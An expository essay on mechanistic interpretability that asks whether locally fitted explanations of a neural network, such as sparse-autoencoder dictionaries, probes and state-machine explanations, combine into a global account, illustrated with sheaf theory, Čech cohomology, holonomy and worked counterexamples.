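# When locally valid interpretations of a network fail to assemble into a global account

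## What does it mean for local interpretations to fit together?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. Researchers usually fit an explanation to some of the network's internal states, to one kind of text or to a single prompt, and check it there. Wang (2026), in *Separation and Gluing of Explanations on Sites of Dynamical Systems*, regards this locality as a striking feature of current methods and asks whether local explanations combine into a coherent account of the whole network.

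A mathematician raised the same issue in a comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, researcher Leo Gao's December 2025 essay defending the goal of fully understanding neural networks. The mathematician asked whether small subsets could cover all the relevant data, each with a valid mechanistic explanation, while no global explanation exists.

### Activations, features and superposition

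A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, and the vector space containing a layer's activations is called its activation space. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, this space has 768 dimensions.

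Much of the field assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a feature, meaning a property of its input, as a direction in activation space. Under this hypothesis, the component of an activation along the direction measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding more of the direction changes the output accordingly. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find support for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some features are directions. They also list counterexamples, such as features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings.

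A space of n dimensions can contain at most n directions at right angles to one another, but language models appear to represent far more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) explains this by proposing that networks store features along directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with n, but features stored this way interfere with one another. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates the interference with five directions in a plane, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon. When features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation is y = f₁ + f₂. Projecting y onto f₁ should give 1, but it gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, because f₂ has a component along f₁. The error stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

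Superposition would explain why single neurons, the individual coordinates of a layer, often respond to several unrelated concepts, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can behave this way even when there are enough of them for every feature to have its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long, unknown list, one can try to recover the list from the activations. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild activations under a constraint. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define it by an encoder and a decoder:

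f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation x, with n numbers, into a vector f with m numbers, where m is usually much larger than n. The function σ sets negative values to zero. Each of the m units is a latent, and latent i has a direction dᵢ, column i of the matrix W_dec. The reconstruction x̂ is a constant b_dec plus the sum of the directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its latent's value fᵢ. The list of directions is the dictionary, and m is its width. For one layer of GPT-2 Small, Leask and colleagues used dictionaries with widths from 768 to 98,304.

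In its standard form, training minimises the average of this loss over a large set of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The squared error penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises the use of many latents at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. A direct count of active latents would be a more natural penalty, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training cannot use it. Researchers usually fix the directions at length one, because otherwise an SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate. Even then, the penalty pushes latent values below their proper size. The TopK SAE, a variant, avoids this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the k largest latent values for each activation and setting the rest to zero. According to Barez and colleagues, k commonly lies between 32 and 150.

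A small example shows the arithmetic. In a plane, let one latent, active on texts about blue things, have direction d₁ = (1, 0), and let another, active on texts about squares, have direction d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The network reads a text about a blue square and computes the activation x = (2.6, 0.8). With b_dec at zero, the latent values f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1 rebuild it exactly:

2 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

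The sparsity term is 3λ. Suppose a second dictionary has a single latent for blue squares, whose direction is roughly (0.956, 0.294). A value of 2.72 on that latent reconstructs the same activation, and the sparsity term falls to 2.72λ. The loss is therefore lower with the combined latent, even if the network represents colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues use blue squares to illustrate how this can depend on the dictionary's width. With three colours and three shapes, a narrow dictionary may have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a wider one may have nine, one for each combination.

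A latent is thus a unit of the SAE, and it may or may not correspond to a feature of the network. Classical theorems guarantee a unique dictionary, up to the order and scale of its directions, when the true sums are exactly sparse and the combinations of active features are varied enough. Features in real networks tend to occur together, and Levine notes that this breaks the conditions. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that when two features always appear together, no training objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

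### Comparing two dictionaries

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Since the order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, latent 50 under one seed has no special relation to latent 50 under another. Researchers pair latents by the cosine similarity of their directions:

cos(d, d′) = d · d′ / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

A value of 1 means the directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), pair latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. A less computationally demanding rule matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary and lets several latents share a match. The choice seems to matter little in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports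 that the two rules give almost the same sets of matched latents, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.

The threshold for a match matters more. A common choice is 0.7, and in the example above the combined latent exceeds it for both "blue" (0.96) and "square" (0.81), although the two dictionaries divide the activation differently. Such accidental matches are much rarer in hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly at right angles, but related latents can still produce them. Some researchers therefore add checks. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a latent as shared only if the encoder and decoder weights both pair it with the same latent and both similarities exceed 0.7. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physical equations, compares the scores with those of random dictionaries and checks whether paired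 latents are active on the same inputs.

### Probes and circuits

Another common kind of local interpretation is a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from an activation. In Levine's example, the network has processed "The keys on the table", and a linear probe predicts that the subject is plural if a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates exceeds a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples, so the probe's accuracy is known only for similar text. Even on such text, the probe may detect something that accompanies the property but that the network never uses.

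A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers believe produces one behaviour. Some researchers look for a circuit that reproduces a behaviour across a set of prompts, and others trace the computation on a single prompt. Either explanation is relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. Zhao observes that an account of how a model copies a name in one family of prompts does not automatically explain how it answers factual questions.

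Testing a circuit also depends on the choice of data. One method replaces every component outside the circuit with its average value and checks whether the network still behaves the same way. The average can be taken over prompts for the task or over all of the training text. Gao's team used all of the training text, which he considers a slightly stronger test in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

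### What a global account requires

Each local interpretation is fitted to one region, which is either a part of activation space or the set of inputs that lands there. For the interpretations to fit together, their regions must jointly cover everything the global account is supposed to explain. Where two regions overlap, their interpretations must agree on the shared inputs. Two dictionaries agree if a fixed rule converts one description into the other; their lists need not be identical, since the order of latents is arbitrary. Finally, a single account, defined everywhere, must reduce to each local interpretation when restricted to that interpretation's region. *Gluing Explanations in Projective Interpretability* (Wang, 2026) sets out coverings and restrictions of this kind for explanations, using sheaf theory, the part of mathematics that deals with passing from local data to global data.

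Requiring local interpretations to fit together into a global account rules nothing out unless one also specifies what kind of account is acceptable. Otherwise the network itself would qualify, since it reproduces its own behaviour on every input, yet nobody would accept it as an explanation. A researcher might ask for a single linear probe, a single dictionary of a given width or a circuit below a certain size, and whether the local interpretations fit together can depend on which of these is required.

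Suppose an activation has two coordinates, s and t. The coordinate t is 1 in statements and −1 in questions. In statements, s = 1 marks a plural subject and s = −1 a singular one, and in questions the signs are reversed. The probe "plural if s > 0" is right on every statement, and "plural if s < 0" is right on every question. No input is both a statement and a question, so the probes cannot conflict. Yet no single linear probe works for both. The plural cases are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), opposite corners of a square, the singular cases are at the other two corners, and no straight line separates the two pairs. The rule "plural if st > 0" works for both statements and questions, so a global account exists if we allow products of coordinates.

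### No global account, or too many

The linear probes in this example fail to join because no global account of the required kind exists. Interpretations can also fail to fit together when several global accounts exist and the fitting method returns an arbitrary one. Both failures can appear as disagreement between interpretations, so they are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. The first requires either allowing a richer kind of account or giving up on a global one. When several accounts exist, we need a reason to prefer one of them or a way to make every fit produce the same one.

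Two related conditions in sheaf theory are gluing, which requires that compatible local explanations come from at least one global explanation, and separation, which requires that they come from at most one. Wang proves separation when explanations that predict the same outputs count as the same. But separation takes the local pieces as fixed, so it doesn't address the arbitrary choice in dictionary learning, which happens earlier, when training selects the pieces.

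Two dictionaries that differ only in seed cover the same region, and each is a complete candidate account of it, so there are no separate pieces to join. They often disagree, which is evidence that the method has several solutions, not that a global account is impossible.

Random seeds matter for gluing when researchers fit regions separately. Suppose they fit one dictionary to writing about art and another to product catalogues, with some texts belonging to both. The first dictionary has separate latents for "blue" and "square", and the second has one latent for blue squares. Either scheme could have described all the texts, so a global account exists, but the two dictionaries do not match on the overlap. Fitting the regions jointly, or starting the second fit from the first dictionary, might make them match. Neither method would help if no single dictionary of the permitted width could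 describe both regions well.

Two dictionaries for the same region can differ when only the seed changes, so an experimenter has to measure that difference first. Only a larger mismatch between dictionaries for different regions suggests that the regions themselves differ. Even then, it does not prove that no global account exists, since a better method might find one.

### Claims about all inputs

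The distinction matters because some of the claims people want from interpretability are universal. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) gives "a model will never lie" as an example of what safety requires. He hoped that researchers could enumerate a complete set of features and so reason about everything a model might do, though he called this hope highly speculative.

Local explanations could support such a claim without a single global dictionary, but only if the regions cover every input the model might receive and "lying" means the same thing in each of them. Suppose an auditor finds a latent for deception in legal text but cannot match it to any latent in a dictionary for casual conversation. The auditor then cannot use the latent's absence in conversation to judge whether the model deceives there.

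Full understanding may be impossible in any case. One reply to Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that a person cannot keep every detail of a large AI system in mind. Narrowing the goal to one question does not remove the difficulty, according to the reply, because answering it with certainty would still require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the system invalidates the answer. Gao concedes that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible, but defends the attempt as a bet that would bring large benefits if it succeeded.

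## How can local coordinates match on every overlap and still not join?

The probes for statements and questions covered regions that shared no inputs. Local descriptions can also fail to join when their regions overlap and every neighbouring pair fits together. The days of the week give a small example.

### A week on a circle

Arrange the hours of a week on a circle, much as some language models seem to arrange the weekdays in activation space. The start of Monday is at 0°, and each day takes up 360/7, or about 51.4°. Three arcs cover the circle:

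- A, from −10° to 130° (Sunday evening to Wednesday midday)
- B, from 110° to 250° (early Wednesday to Friday evening)
- C, from 230° to 370° (Friday midday to early Monday)

Each arc with its angle is a chart, meaning a region with its own coordinate. A and B give every moment in their overlap the same angle, so 08:00 on Wednesday is 120° on both. B and C also agree where they overlap on Friday. But where A and C overlap, the reading on C is always exactly 360° higher, so the start of Monday is 0° on A and 360° on C. These two charts still match, in the sense that a fixed rule, "subtract 360", converts readings on C into readings on A. Such a rule is called a transition map.

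Let m_AB be the reading on A minus the reading on B where the two arcs overlap, and define m_BC and m_CA in the same way. Then m_AB = 0, m_BC = 0 and m_CA = 360.

The position of zero on each arc is arbitrary, so we can try to remove the mismatch by moving the zero. Subtracting 360 from every reading on C makes C agree with A, but then C disagrees with B on Friday. Subtracting 360 from every reading on B as well moves the mismatch to Wednesday. We can also spread the mismatch evenly over the three overlaps.

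| Added to A, B, C | m_AB | m_BC | m_CA | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 360 | 360 |
| 0, 0, −360 | 0 | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| 0, −360, −360 | 360 | 0 | 0 | 360 |
| 0, −120, −240 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 360 |

The sum never changes. If we add r_A, r_B and r_C to the readings on the three arcs, the mismatches become

m_AB + r_A − r_B

m_BC + r_B − r_C

m_CA + r_C − r_A

and each r appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Three mismatches of zero would have a sum of zero, so no choice of r_A, r_B and r_C can remove all three.

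If the sum had been zero, we could have joined the arcs by shifting B to agree with A, then C to agree with B, and C would automatically have agreed with A. With more regions, the sum must be zero around every loop. Ghrist and Ghrist (2026) prove this in *Impossible by Degrees* for systems whose parts each have two possible states, and their proof carries over to angles. We choose a zero point in one region and carry it along a path of overlaps to each of the others. Two paths to the same region form a loop, so they give the same zero point exactly when the sum around that loop is zero.

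In *On the Cohomology of Impossible Figures* (1992), Roger Penrose used the same calculation to explain the tribar, a drawing of three beams that seem to meet at right angles but form a triangle. He cut the drawing into three overlapping pieces. Each piece depicts a possible object but does not determine how far away that object is. Where pieces i and j overlap, let dᵢⱼ be the distance to object i divided by the distance to object j. Moving one object nearer changes two of these ratios but does not change the product d₁₂d₂₃d₃₁. The figure is possible only if some choice of distances makes all three ratios equal to 1, and no choice does so for the tribar. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences and the product into a sum, as in the week.

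### Presheaves, sheaves and gluing

Sheaf theory describes such situations in general terms, and *Applied Sheaf Theory For Multi-agent Artificial Intelligence (Reinforcement Learning) Systems* (Schmid, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A presheaf F assigns to each region U a set F(U) of objects defined on U, and a rule for restricting those objects to any smaller region inside U. Restricting an object to its own region must leave it unchanged, and restricting in two steps must give the same result as restricting in one.

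For the week, let F(U) contain every continuous reading on U that rises by one degree for each degree travelled around the circle. Restricting a reading to part of an arc means ignoring the rest.

A presheaf is a sheaf if it satisfies two conditions whenever smaller regions Uᵢ cover a region U:

- Separation: if two objects in F(U) have the same restriction to every Uᵢ, they are the same object.
- Gluing: if objects sᵢ in F(Uᵢ) agree on every overlap, some object in F(U) restricts to sᵢ on each Uᵢ.

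Continuous functions form a sheaf because we can define the joint function point by point, using whichever piece covers the point. Angle readings form a sheaf for the same reason. The week therefore does not violate the gluing condition, which applies only to pieces that agree exactly. Each arc has infinitely many readings, one for each position of zero, but no choice of one reading per arc agrees on all three overlaps, so the set F(U) for the whole circle is empty.

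For linear probes, by contrast, local labels can agree without joining. Suppose F(U) is the set of singular/plural labellings of the inputs in U that some linear probe can produce. F is a presheaf, and it satisfies separation because the labels on the parts determine the labels on the whole. Gluing fails because the correct labels for statements and for questions agree on their empty overlap, but no single linear probe produces both. Schmid's example of a presheaf that is not a sheaf has the same structure. If each region may be assigned only one constant, two separate regions can be assigned 1 and 2 without conflict, but no single constant restricts to both.

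Exact agreement does not guarantee a global object for the probes. It would for the week, but there the pieces agree only after corrections, and the corrections are incompatible. Cohomology measures this incompatibility.

### Cocycles and Čech cohomology

Let regions Uᵢ cover a space, and for each overlap let tᵢⱼ be the amount by which the description on Uᵢ exceeds the description on Uⱼ. Where three regions meet, these differences must be consistent:

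tᵢⱼ + tⱼₖ = tᵢₖ

Mathematicians call a family of differences with this property a cocycle. No moment of the week lies in all three arcs, so this property holds automatically, and any three numbers form a cocycle.

A cocycle is a coboundary if there are adjustments sᵢ, one for each region, such that

tᵢⱼ = sᵢ − sⱼ

on every overlap. Subtracting sᵢ from the description on each Uᵢ then makes all the descriptions agree. The first Čech cohomology, written H¹, is the set of cocycles after we count two of them as the same whenever they differ by a coboundary:

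H¹ = cocycles / coboundaries

The class of a cocycle is its place in this set, and it is zero exactly when the cocycle is a coboundary.

For the week, a cocycle is a triple (m_AB, m_BC, m_CA), so the cocycles form a three-dimensional space. The coboundaries are the triples whose entries sum to zero, and they form a plane in that space. H¹ is the quotient of the cocycles by the coboundaries, so two cocycles belong to the same class exactly when their entries have the same sum. H¹ is therefore a copy of the real line, and the class of the week is 360.

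*Obstructions to Reality* (Ghrist and Cooperband, 2025) sets up the same calculation for any network of regions. It also defines H⁰, which for the week consists of the adjustments that leave every mismatch unchanged, namely those that add the same amount to all three arcs. If a global reading existed, H⁰ would measure how much freedom remained in choosing it.

H¹ thus concerns whether a global object exists, and H⁰ how many there are. Ghrist and Ghrist call the two phenomena impossibility and ambiguity. Their example of ambiguity is the Necker cube, a wireframe drawing that a viewer can see facing either forward or backward. A grid of such cubes, in which neighbours must face the same way, has two global readings. Nothing in the drawing favours either, so an algorithm that returned one would be choosing arbitrarily, and H¹ would not detect this. Their example of impossibility is a ring of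 meshing gears. Neighbouring gears must turn in opposite directions, so a ring with an odd number of gears cannot turn.

If the class is non-zero, no set of permitted adjustments, one per region, can make the given pieces agree everywhere. In the week example, choosing different zeros or cutting the circle into shorter arcs won't help, because the mismatches around the loop will still add up to 360.

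The proof depends on letting each arc add only a constant. Schmid notes that H¹ can be non-zero for constants but vanishes for continuous functions on ordinary spaces, because these are flexible enough to absorb any mismatch. In the week example, we can leave C unchanged up to 250°, subtract an amount that grows steadily from 0 to 360 as the original reading goes from 250° to 350°, and subtract 360 from there on. C then agrees with both neighbours, and the three readings join into one continuous function on the circle. But this function falls from 250 to −10 between Friday evening and Sunday evening. The value 120 now stands for both 08:00 on Wednesday and 20:00 on Saturday, so we can no longer read the time from the function.

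### From angles to axes

A local interpretation of activations usually has several directions, not one angle. Suppose that each region has its own d axes, all of length one and at right angles to one another. On an overlap, a d-by-d matrix Ωᵢⱼ converts coordinates in region j into coordinates in region i. Because both sets of axes are perpendicular and of unit length, the matrix is orthogonal, meaning that ΩᵢⱼΩᵢⱼᵀ is the identity matrix I. It represents a rotation, a reflection or a combination of the two. Scoccola and Perea (2021), in *Approximate and discrete Euclidean vector bundles*, state the cocycle condition for such matrices, with multiplication in place of addition:

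ΩᵢⱼΩⱼₖ = Ωᵢₖ

The counterpart of the sum around the loop is a product:

H = Ω_AB Ω_BC Ω_CA

This product is the holonomy of the loop, the net change after we carry coordinates all the way around it. Robert Ghrist described the idea to Scientific American as "you walk around a loop, and something has changed."

If we choose new axes in each region by applying orthogonal matrices Θ_A, Θ_B and Θ_C, the factors in the middle cancel and H becomes Θ_A H Θ_A⁻¹. The matrix H can change because matrix multiplication depends on order, but it still represents the same rotation or reflection, described in different axes. The identity therefore stays the identity, and no choice of fixed axes will turn any other H into it. Gao, Brodzki and Mukherjee (2016), in *The Geometry of Synchronization Problems and Learning Group Actions*, prove the general version: pairwise alignments on a network can be made globally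 consistent exactly when the holonomy is trivial.

Dictionaries could in principle show the same effect. Three regions, A, B and C, might each have a dictionary of two latents at right angles, with every latent perfectly matched in each neighbouring dictionary. Following the matches from A to B to C and back to A could still lead from latent 1 to latent 2. The holonomy would then be the matrix that swaps the two coordinates. A researcher who compared the dictionaries two at a time would find perfect agreement, but could not name the latents consistently across all three.

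The simplest case has one axis per region, so that each transition map is just 1 or −1. Take a strip of paper, give one end a half-twist and glue the ends together to make a Möbius strip. Divide it into three overlapping pieces and draw an arrow across each. We can make the arrows agree between A and B and between B and C, but between C and A they point in opposite directions. The holonomy is

1 · 1 · (−1) = −1

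Reversing the arrow on B changes two of the signs and gives (−1) · (−1) · (−1), which is still −1. No choice of arrows works for the whole strip, although any two of the pieces could share a direction.

The number of mismatched overlaps therefore doesn't reliably show whether the pieces can join. If four regions form a ring with −1 on every overlap, the signs multiply to a holonomy of 1, and reversing the arrows in alternate regions makes them all agree. If only one overlap has −1, no set of reversals makes all the regions agree. Ghrist and Ghrist describe a mechanical version with gears on a Möbius strip. A ring with an odd number of gears locks on a flat surface, but on the strip it turns freely because the half-twist adds another factor of −1.

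With two or more axes, if the axes in region C may turn gradually from one end to the other, they can absorb a holonomy that is a 90° rotation, just as the varying adjustment absorbed the 360° in the week. They cannot absorb a reflection, because its determinant is −1 and the determinant of an orthogonal matrix cannot change continuously from 1 to −1. The sign of the determinant around each loop defines the first Stiefel–Whitney class, which researchers can estimate from data. Scoccola and Perea describe this class as the test for whether a family of vector spaces has a consistent orientation.

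### Holes and small errors

A loop can have non-trivial holonomy because it surrounds a hole or because the transition maps are inconsistent somewhere inside it. If the three arcs of the week had a moment in common, with readings a, b and c, the differences (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) would sum to zero. The mismatch of 360 is possible only because the arcs leave the middle of the circle empty. When regions fill the inside of a loop and the transition maps are consistent wherever three regions meet, the holonomy is trivial. Ghrist and Ghrist prove a more general result for two-state systems, that the holonomy around a loop equals the sum of the inconsistencies inside it.

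Transition maps estimated from data satisfy the cocycle condition only approximately, so small errors can accumulate around a long loop. Scoccola and Perea show that the matrices still determine an exact family of vector spaces if the difference between ΩᵢⱼΩⱼₖ and Ωᵢₖ, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, stays below 1/2 for every triple.

Small inconsistencies can also add up to a real obstruction. In cryo-electron microscopy, biologists reconstruct the shape of a molecule from flat images taken from unknown directions. A rotation aligns any two images taken from nearly the same direction, and the rotations for three such images are almost consistent. Yet no choice of rotations aligns all the images at once, because the viewing directions form a sphere, and no one can choose an "up" direction at each point of a sphere so that it varies continuously. The obstruction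 comes from the small inconsistencies, which accumulate over the sphere instead of cancelling. It does not come from a loop around a hole, since every loop on a sphere can shrink to a point. Scoccola and Perea use a further class, the Euler class, to detect this obstruction from the images.

An experimenter who finds a non-trivial holonomy therefore needs to check the triples inside the loop before concluding anything about its shape. Even if the triples are consistent, the result applies only to the kind of coordinates the experimenter chose.

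### An obstruction to what?

No continuous numerical coordinate can give every moment of the week a different value. Let f be any continuous real-valued function on the circle, and let g(x) = f(x) − f(x + 180°). Then g(x + 180°) = −g(x), so g must be zero somewhere, and there f has the same value at two moments half a week apart. This argument doesn't depend on dividing the circle into arcs or choosing where each coordinate starts, so it rules out every continuous numerical coordinate, not just angles.

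But the two numbers (cos x, sin x) vary continuously, identify every moment and need no charts. The start of Monday is (1, 0), and the start of Tuesday is about (0.62, 0.78). A single number can also identify every moment if it is allowed to jump. For example, the angle can run from 0° up to 360° and restart at 0° when Monday begins.

A similar workaround exists for the Möbius strip. Let x be the angle around the circle, and consider a line through the origin of a plane at angle x/2. After a full circuit, the line is back where it started, but the unit vector v = (cos(x/2), sin(x/2)) along it has become −v. The matrix vvᵀ is the same for v and −v, so its entries, (1 + cos x)/2, (sin x)/2 and (1 − cos x)/2, return to their starting values. We can therefore describe the line globally if we don't specify which direction along it is positive.

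All the activations of a neural network layer lie in one vector space, so a global coordinate system always exists, whatever the holonomy between local charts. An obstruction can arise only if the global account must also meet a requirement such as having few dimensions, being sparse or consisting of meaningful units.

A circle has one dimension, but describing all of it continuously takes two coordinates, so a global description fails if it is limited to one. For curved spaces in general, Scoccola and Perea note that Stiefel–Whitney classes can rule out fitting the space into n dimensions when n is small. They do not rule it out when n is large, and activation space usually has many dimensions.

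A limit on dictionary size can have a similar effect. Suppose the activations form a circle of radius one in a plane, and a sparse autoencoder with non-negative latent values has to rebuild them with its constant b_dec at zero. The arcs A, B and C each cover 140°, so two latents pointing to the ends of an arc can rebuild every activation on it exactly. No two latents can rebuild the whole circle, because non-negative sums of two directions never cover the plane. Four latents pointing to 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° can, with at most two active at once. Two latents pointing to 0° and 90° are also enough if b_dec may be (−1, −1), because their values at angle x, 1 + cos x and 1 + sin x, are never negative.

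The requirement of meaningful units is the hardest to state mathematically. Cosine and sine describe the week perfectly, but neither number alone corresponds to a day, and a researcher may want latents that do. Wang builds this requirement into the definition of an explanation with a "judge", a map from the system's inputs and outputs to concepts that people can interpret. The same system can have different local-to-global properties under different judges. Wang also points out that cohomology is difficult to apply here. Angles have differences and axes have transition matrices, but explanations form a plain set, with no obvious way to subtract one from another. Measuring an obstruction between them would require a suitable notion of difference, which Wang leaves to future work.

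## Can explanations of a network's behaviour be compatible and still not combine?

We can ask whether explanations satisfy separation and gluing even without a way to subtract one explanation from another. Wang's *Separation and Gluing of Explanations on Sites of Dynamical Systems*, a draft from March 2026, studies this question. The paper uses category theory, but the results that matter for interpretability have direct proofs that don't depend on it.

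### Machines, judges and explanations

Wang treats a network as a machine with states. From a state s and an input i, the machine moves to a state t and produces an output o:

α(s, i) = (t, o)

In a neural network, s could be the activation at one layer and t the activation at the next. A network that has no memory and maps each input directly to an output has a single state.

The judge consists of two functions, chosen by the researcher, that translate inputs and outputs into interpretable terms. The input function, j_I, might reduce each word of a review to "positive" or "negative", and the output function, j_O, might reduce the network's output to a sentiment score. An explanation cannot distinguish two inputs that have the same translation.

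An explanation is a second machine, usually a simpler one, that reads translated inputs and produces translated outputs. It comes with a map ψ from the network's states to its own. Whenever α(s, i) = (t, o), the second machine's rule α′ must satisfy

α′(ψ(s), j_I(i)) = (ψ(t), j_O(o))

Translating and then running the explanation must give the same result as running the network and then translating. An explanation of one region has to meet this condition only for the states and inputs in that region.

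This definition covers several familiar methods. A probe that predicts a concept score from interpretable inputs is an explanation with one state, and a finite-state machine extracted from a transformer that processes a formal language is an explanation with several.

### When two explanations count as the same

To check whether local explanations agree on an overlap, we need a criterion for when two explanations are the same. Wang compares several criteria, and whether separation and gluing hold depends on which one we choose.

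| Two explanations are the same if they | Separation | Gluing |
|---|---|---|
| use the same machine and the same map | yes | yes |
| contain a common machine that already explains the region | no | yes |
| predict the same outputs for every sequence of translated inputs | yes | no |
| predict the same outputs for translated inputs that occur in the region | not always | not always |

Requiring the machines to be identical is too strict to be useful, because two researchers who wrote down the same machine with different state names would count as disagreeing.

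Requiring only a common part is a weaker condition, but whether it holds still depends on internal structure. For example, a system that always gives the same output could be explained by a machine that cycles through three states or by one that cycles through six. The two machines make identical predictions, but they have no common part, because the six-state cycle contains no smaller machine and doesn't fit inside the three-state cycle. Wang proves gluing for this condition by joining the local machines along their common parts. The proof allows discontinuous functions, and Wang has not established the result for continuous functions, which are the usual case in neural networks.

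Comparing explanations only by their predictions ignores their internal structure. Wang (2026), in *Presheaves of Explanations on Categories of Systems*, calls this the natural choice for interpretability, because we care about what an explanation predicts. Separation holds because if two explanations predict differently, they must do so from some starting state, and some region contains that state.

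Separation can fail if we compare predictions in each region only for inputs that occur there. Suppose one region contains only the input a and another only the input b. Two global explanations may agree on every sequence of a's and every sequence of b's, and therefore agree in both regions, but differ on the sequence a, b.

Wang summarises the results as a trade-off in which finer notions of sameness allow gluing but break separation, while coarser ones do the reverse. This describes only the two middle rows of the table, because the strictest notion has both properties and the loosest has neither in general. The results also depend on details that the table does not show. At a workshop in April 2026, Wang warned that "tweaking the definitions gives different results" and that the final versions might differ.

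### A four-state machine

The entry "no" for gluing in the third row rests on a small counterexample. The machine has four states, two inputs and two outputs:

| State | On input a | On input b |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | output 0, stay at s₀ | output 0, go to s₂ |
| s₁ | output 1, stay at s₁ | output 1, stay at s₁ |
| s₂ | output 1, go to s₁ | output 1, go to s₁ |
| s₃ | output 1, stay at s₃ | output 1, go to s₂ |

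The judge translates a and b into the same symbol, •, and leaves the outputs unchanged. The two regions are R₁, which contains s₀, s₁ and s₂, and R₂, which contains s₁, s₂ and s₃.

When we restrict a machine to a region, a transition may start inside the region and end outside it. Wang therefore gives each region a set of starting states and a set of arrival states, and each explanation has a separate map for each. The maps may differ even if the sets are the same.

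In R₁, the explanation M₁ has two states. From p₀ it outputs 0 and stays at p₀, and from p₁ it outputs 1 and stays at p₁. As a starting state, s₀ corresponds to p₀, while s₁ and s₂ correspond to p₁. As arrival states, s₀ and s₂ correspond to p₀, and s₁ corresponds to p₁. We can check every transition:

- From s₀ on a, the machine outputs 0 and arrives at s₀. M₁ starts at p₀, outputs 0 and arrives at p₀, as required.
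- From s₀ on b, the machine outputs 0 and arrives at s₂. M₁ again outputs 0 and arrives at p₀, which is correct because s₂ corresponds to p₀ on arrival.
- From s₁ or s₂, on either input, the machine outputs 1 and arrives at s₁. M₁ starts at p₁, outputs 1 and arrives at p₁, as required.

In R₂ every output is 1, so an explanation M₂ with a single state q that always outputs 1 is enough.

The regions share s₁ and s₂. Starting from either, M₁ and M₂ both predict 1 forever, so Wang counts them as compatible. Suppose a global explanation made the same predictions as M₁ on R₁ and as M₂ on R₂, and let p be the state it assigns to s₂ when the machine arrives there. From s₀ the explanation must predict 0 forever, and input b takes the machine from s₀ to s₂, so it must predict 0 from p. From s₃ it must predict 1 forever, and input b again leads to s₂, so it must also predict 1 from p. No state can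 do both, so the two local explanations do not glue.

### Starting states and arrival states

The contradiction depends on M₁ treating s₂ in two ways. M₁ predicts 1 forever if the machine starts at s₂, but 0 forever if the machine has just arrived there. Starting from s₀, the machine outputs 0 and then 1 on inputs b and then a, but M₁ predicts 0 both times. M₁ therefore satisfies the definition for each single step but gets the two-step sequence wrong.

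Suppose we require the two maps to coincide, so that each state of the network corresponds to one state of the explanation. The transitions from s₀ then give

α′(ψ(s₀), •) = (ψ(s₀), 0)

α′(ψ(s₀), •) = (ψ(s₂), 0)

The left-hand sides are the same, so ψ(s₀) = ψ(s₂). But the transition from s₂ requires

α′(ψ(s₂), •) = (ψ(s₁), 1)

The explanation would have to output both 0 and 1 from the same state on the same input, so R₁ has no explanation. The judge has merged two inputs that lead to different later outputs, since from s₀ the sequence a, a produces 0, 0 and the sequence b, a produces 0, 1. The example has only one map, so the failure is local and there is nothing to glue.

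The counterexample would also disappear if we kept two maps but compared explanations on arrival states as well. After arrival at s₂, M₁ predicts 0 and M₂ predicts 1, so the two would not be compatible. Sameness based on a common machine already requires this comparison, which rules out the pair.

Even under Wang's original definition, the four-state machine has a global explanation. The explanation has two states, x and y. State x outputs 0 and goes to y, and y outputs 1 and stays there. As a starting state, s₀ corresponds to x. Everything else, including s₀ as an arrival state, corresponds to y. Every transition passes the test. This explanation predicts 0, 1, 1, … from s₀, which is wrong for the sequence a, a, but M₁ has errors of the same kind. The counterexample therefore shows only that one compatible pair of local explanations does not come from a global explanation.

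With stricter definitions, gluing holds for all finite machines. Suppose every explanation uses a single map, and two explanations are compatible only if they make the same predictions from every state that both regions contain, whether the machine starts or arrives there. For each state of the network, we collect the outputs that the local explanations predict for every possible sequence of translated inputs. Compatibility guarantees that these collections do not conflict, so we can use them as the states of a global machine. On each input, this machine produces the predicted output and moves to the collection of predictions that remain. In Wang's coverings, every pair of state and input belongs to some region whose local explanation handles the transition correctly, so the global machine does too. It needs no more states than the local machines have in total.

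So Wang's theorem is correct under the paper's definitions, but it gives little reason to expect that explanations accurate over many steps will fail to combine. They could still fail to combine if the machine's size is limited, since the global machine may need more states than any local one.

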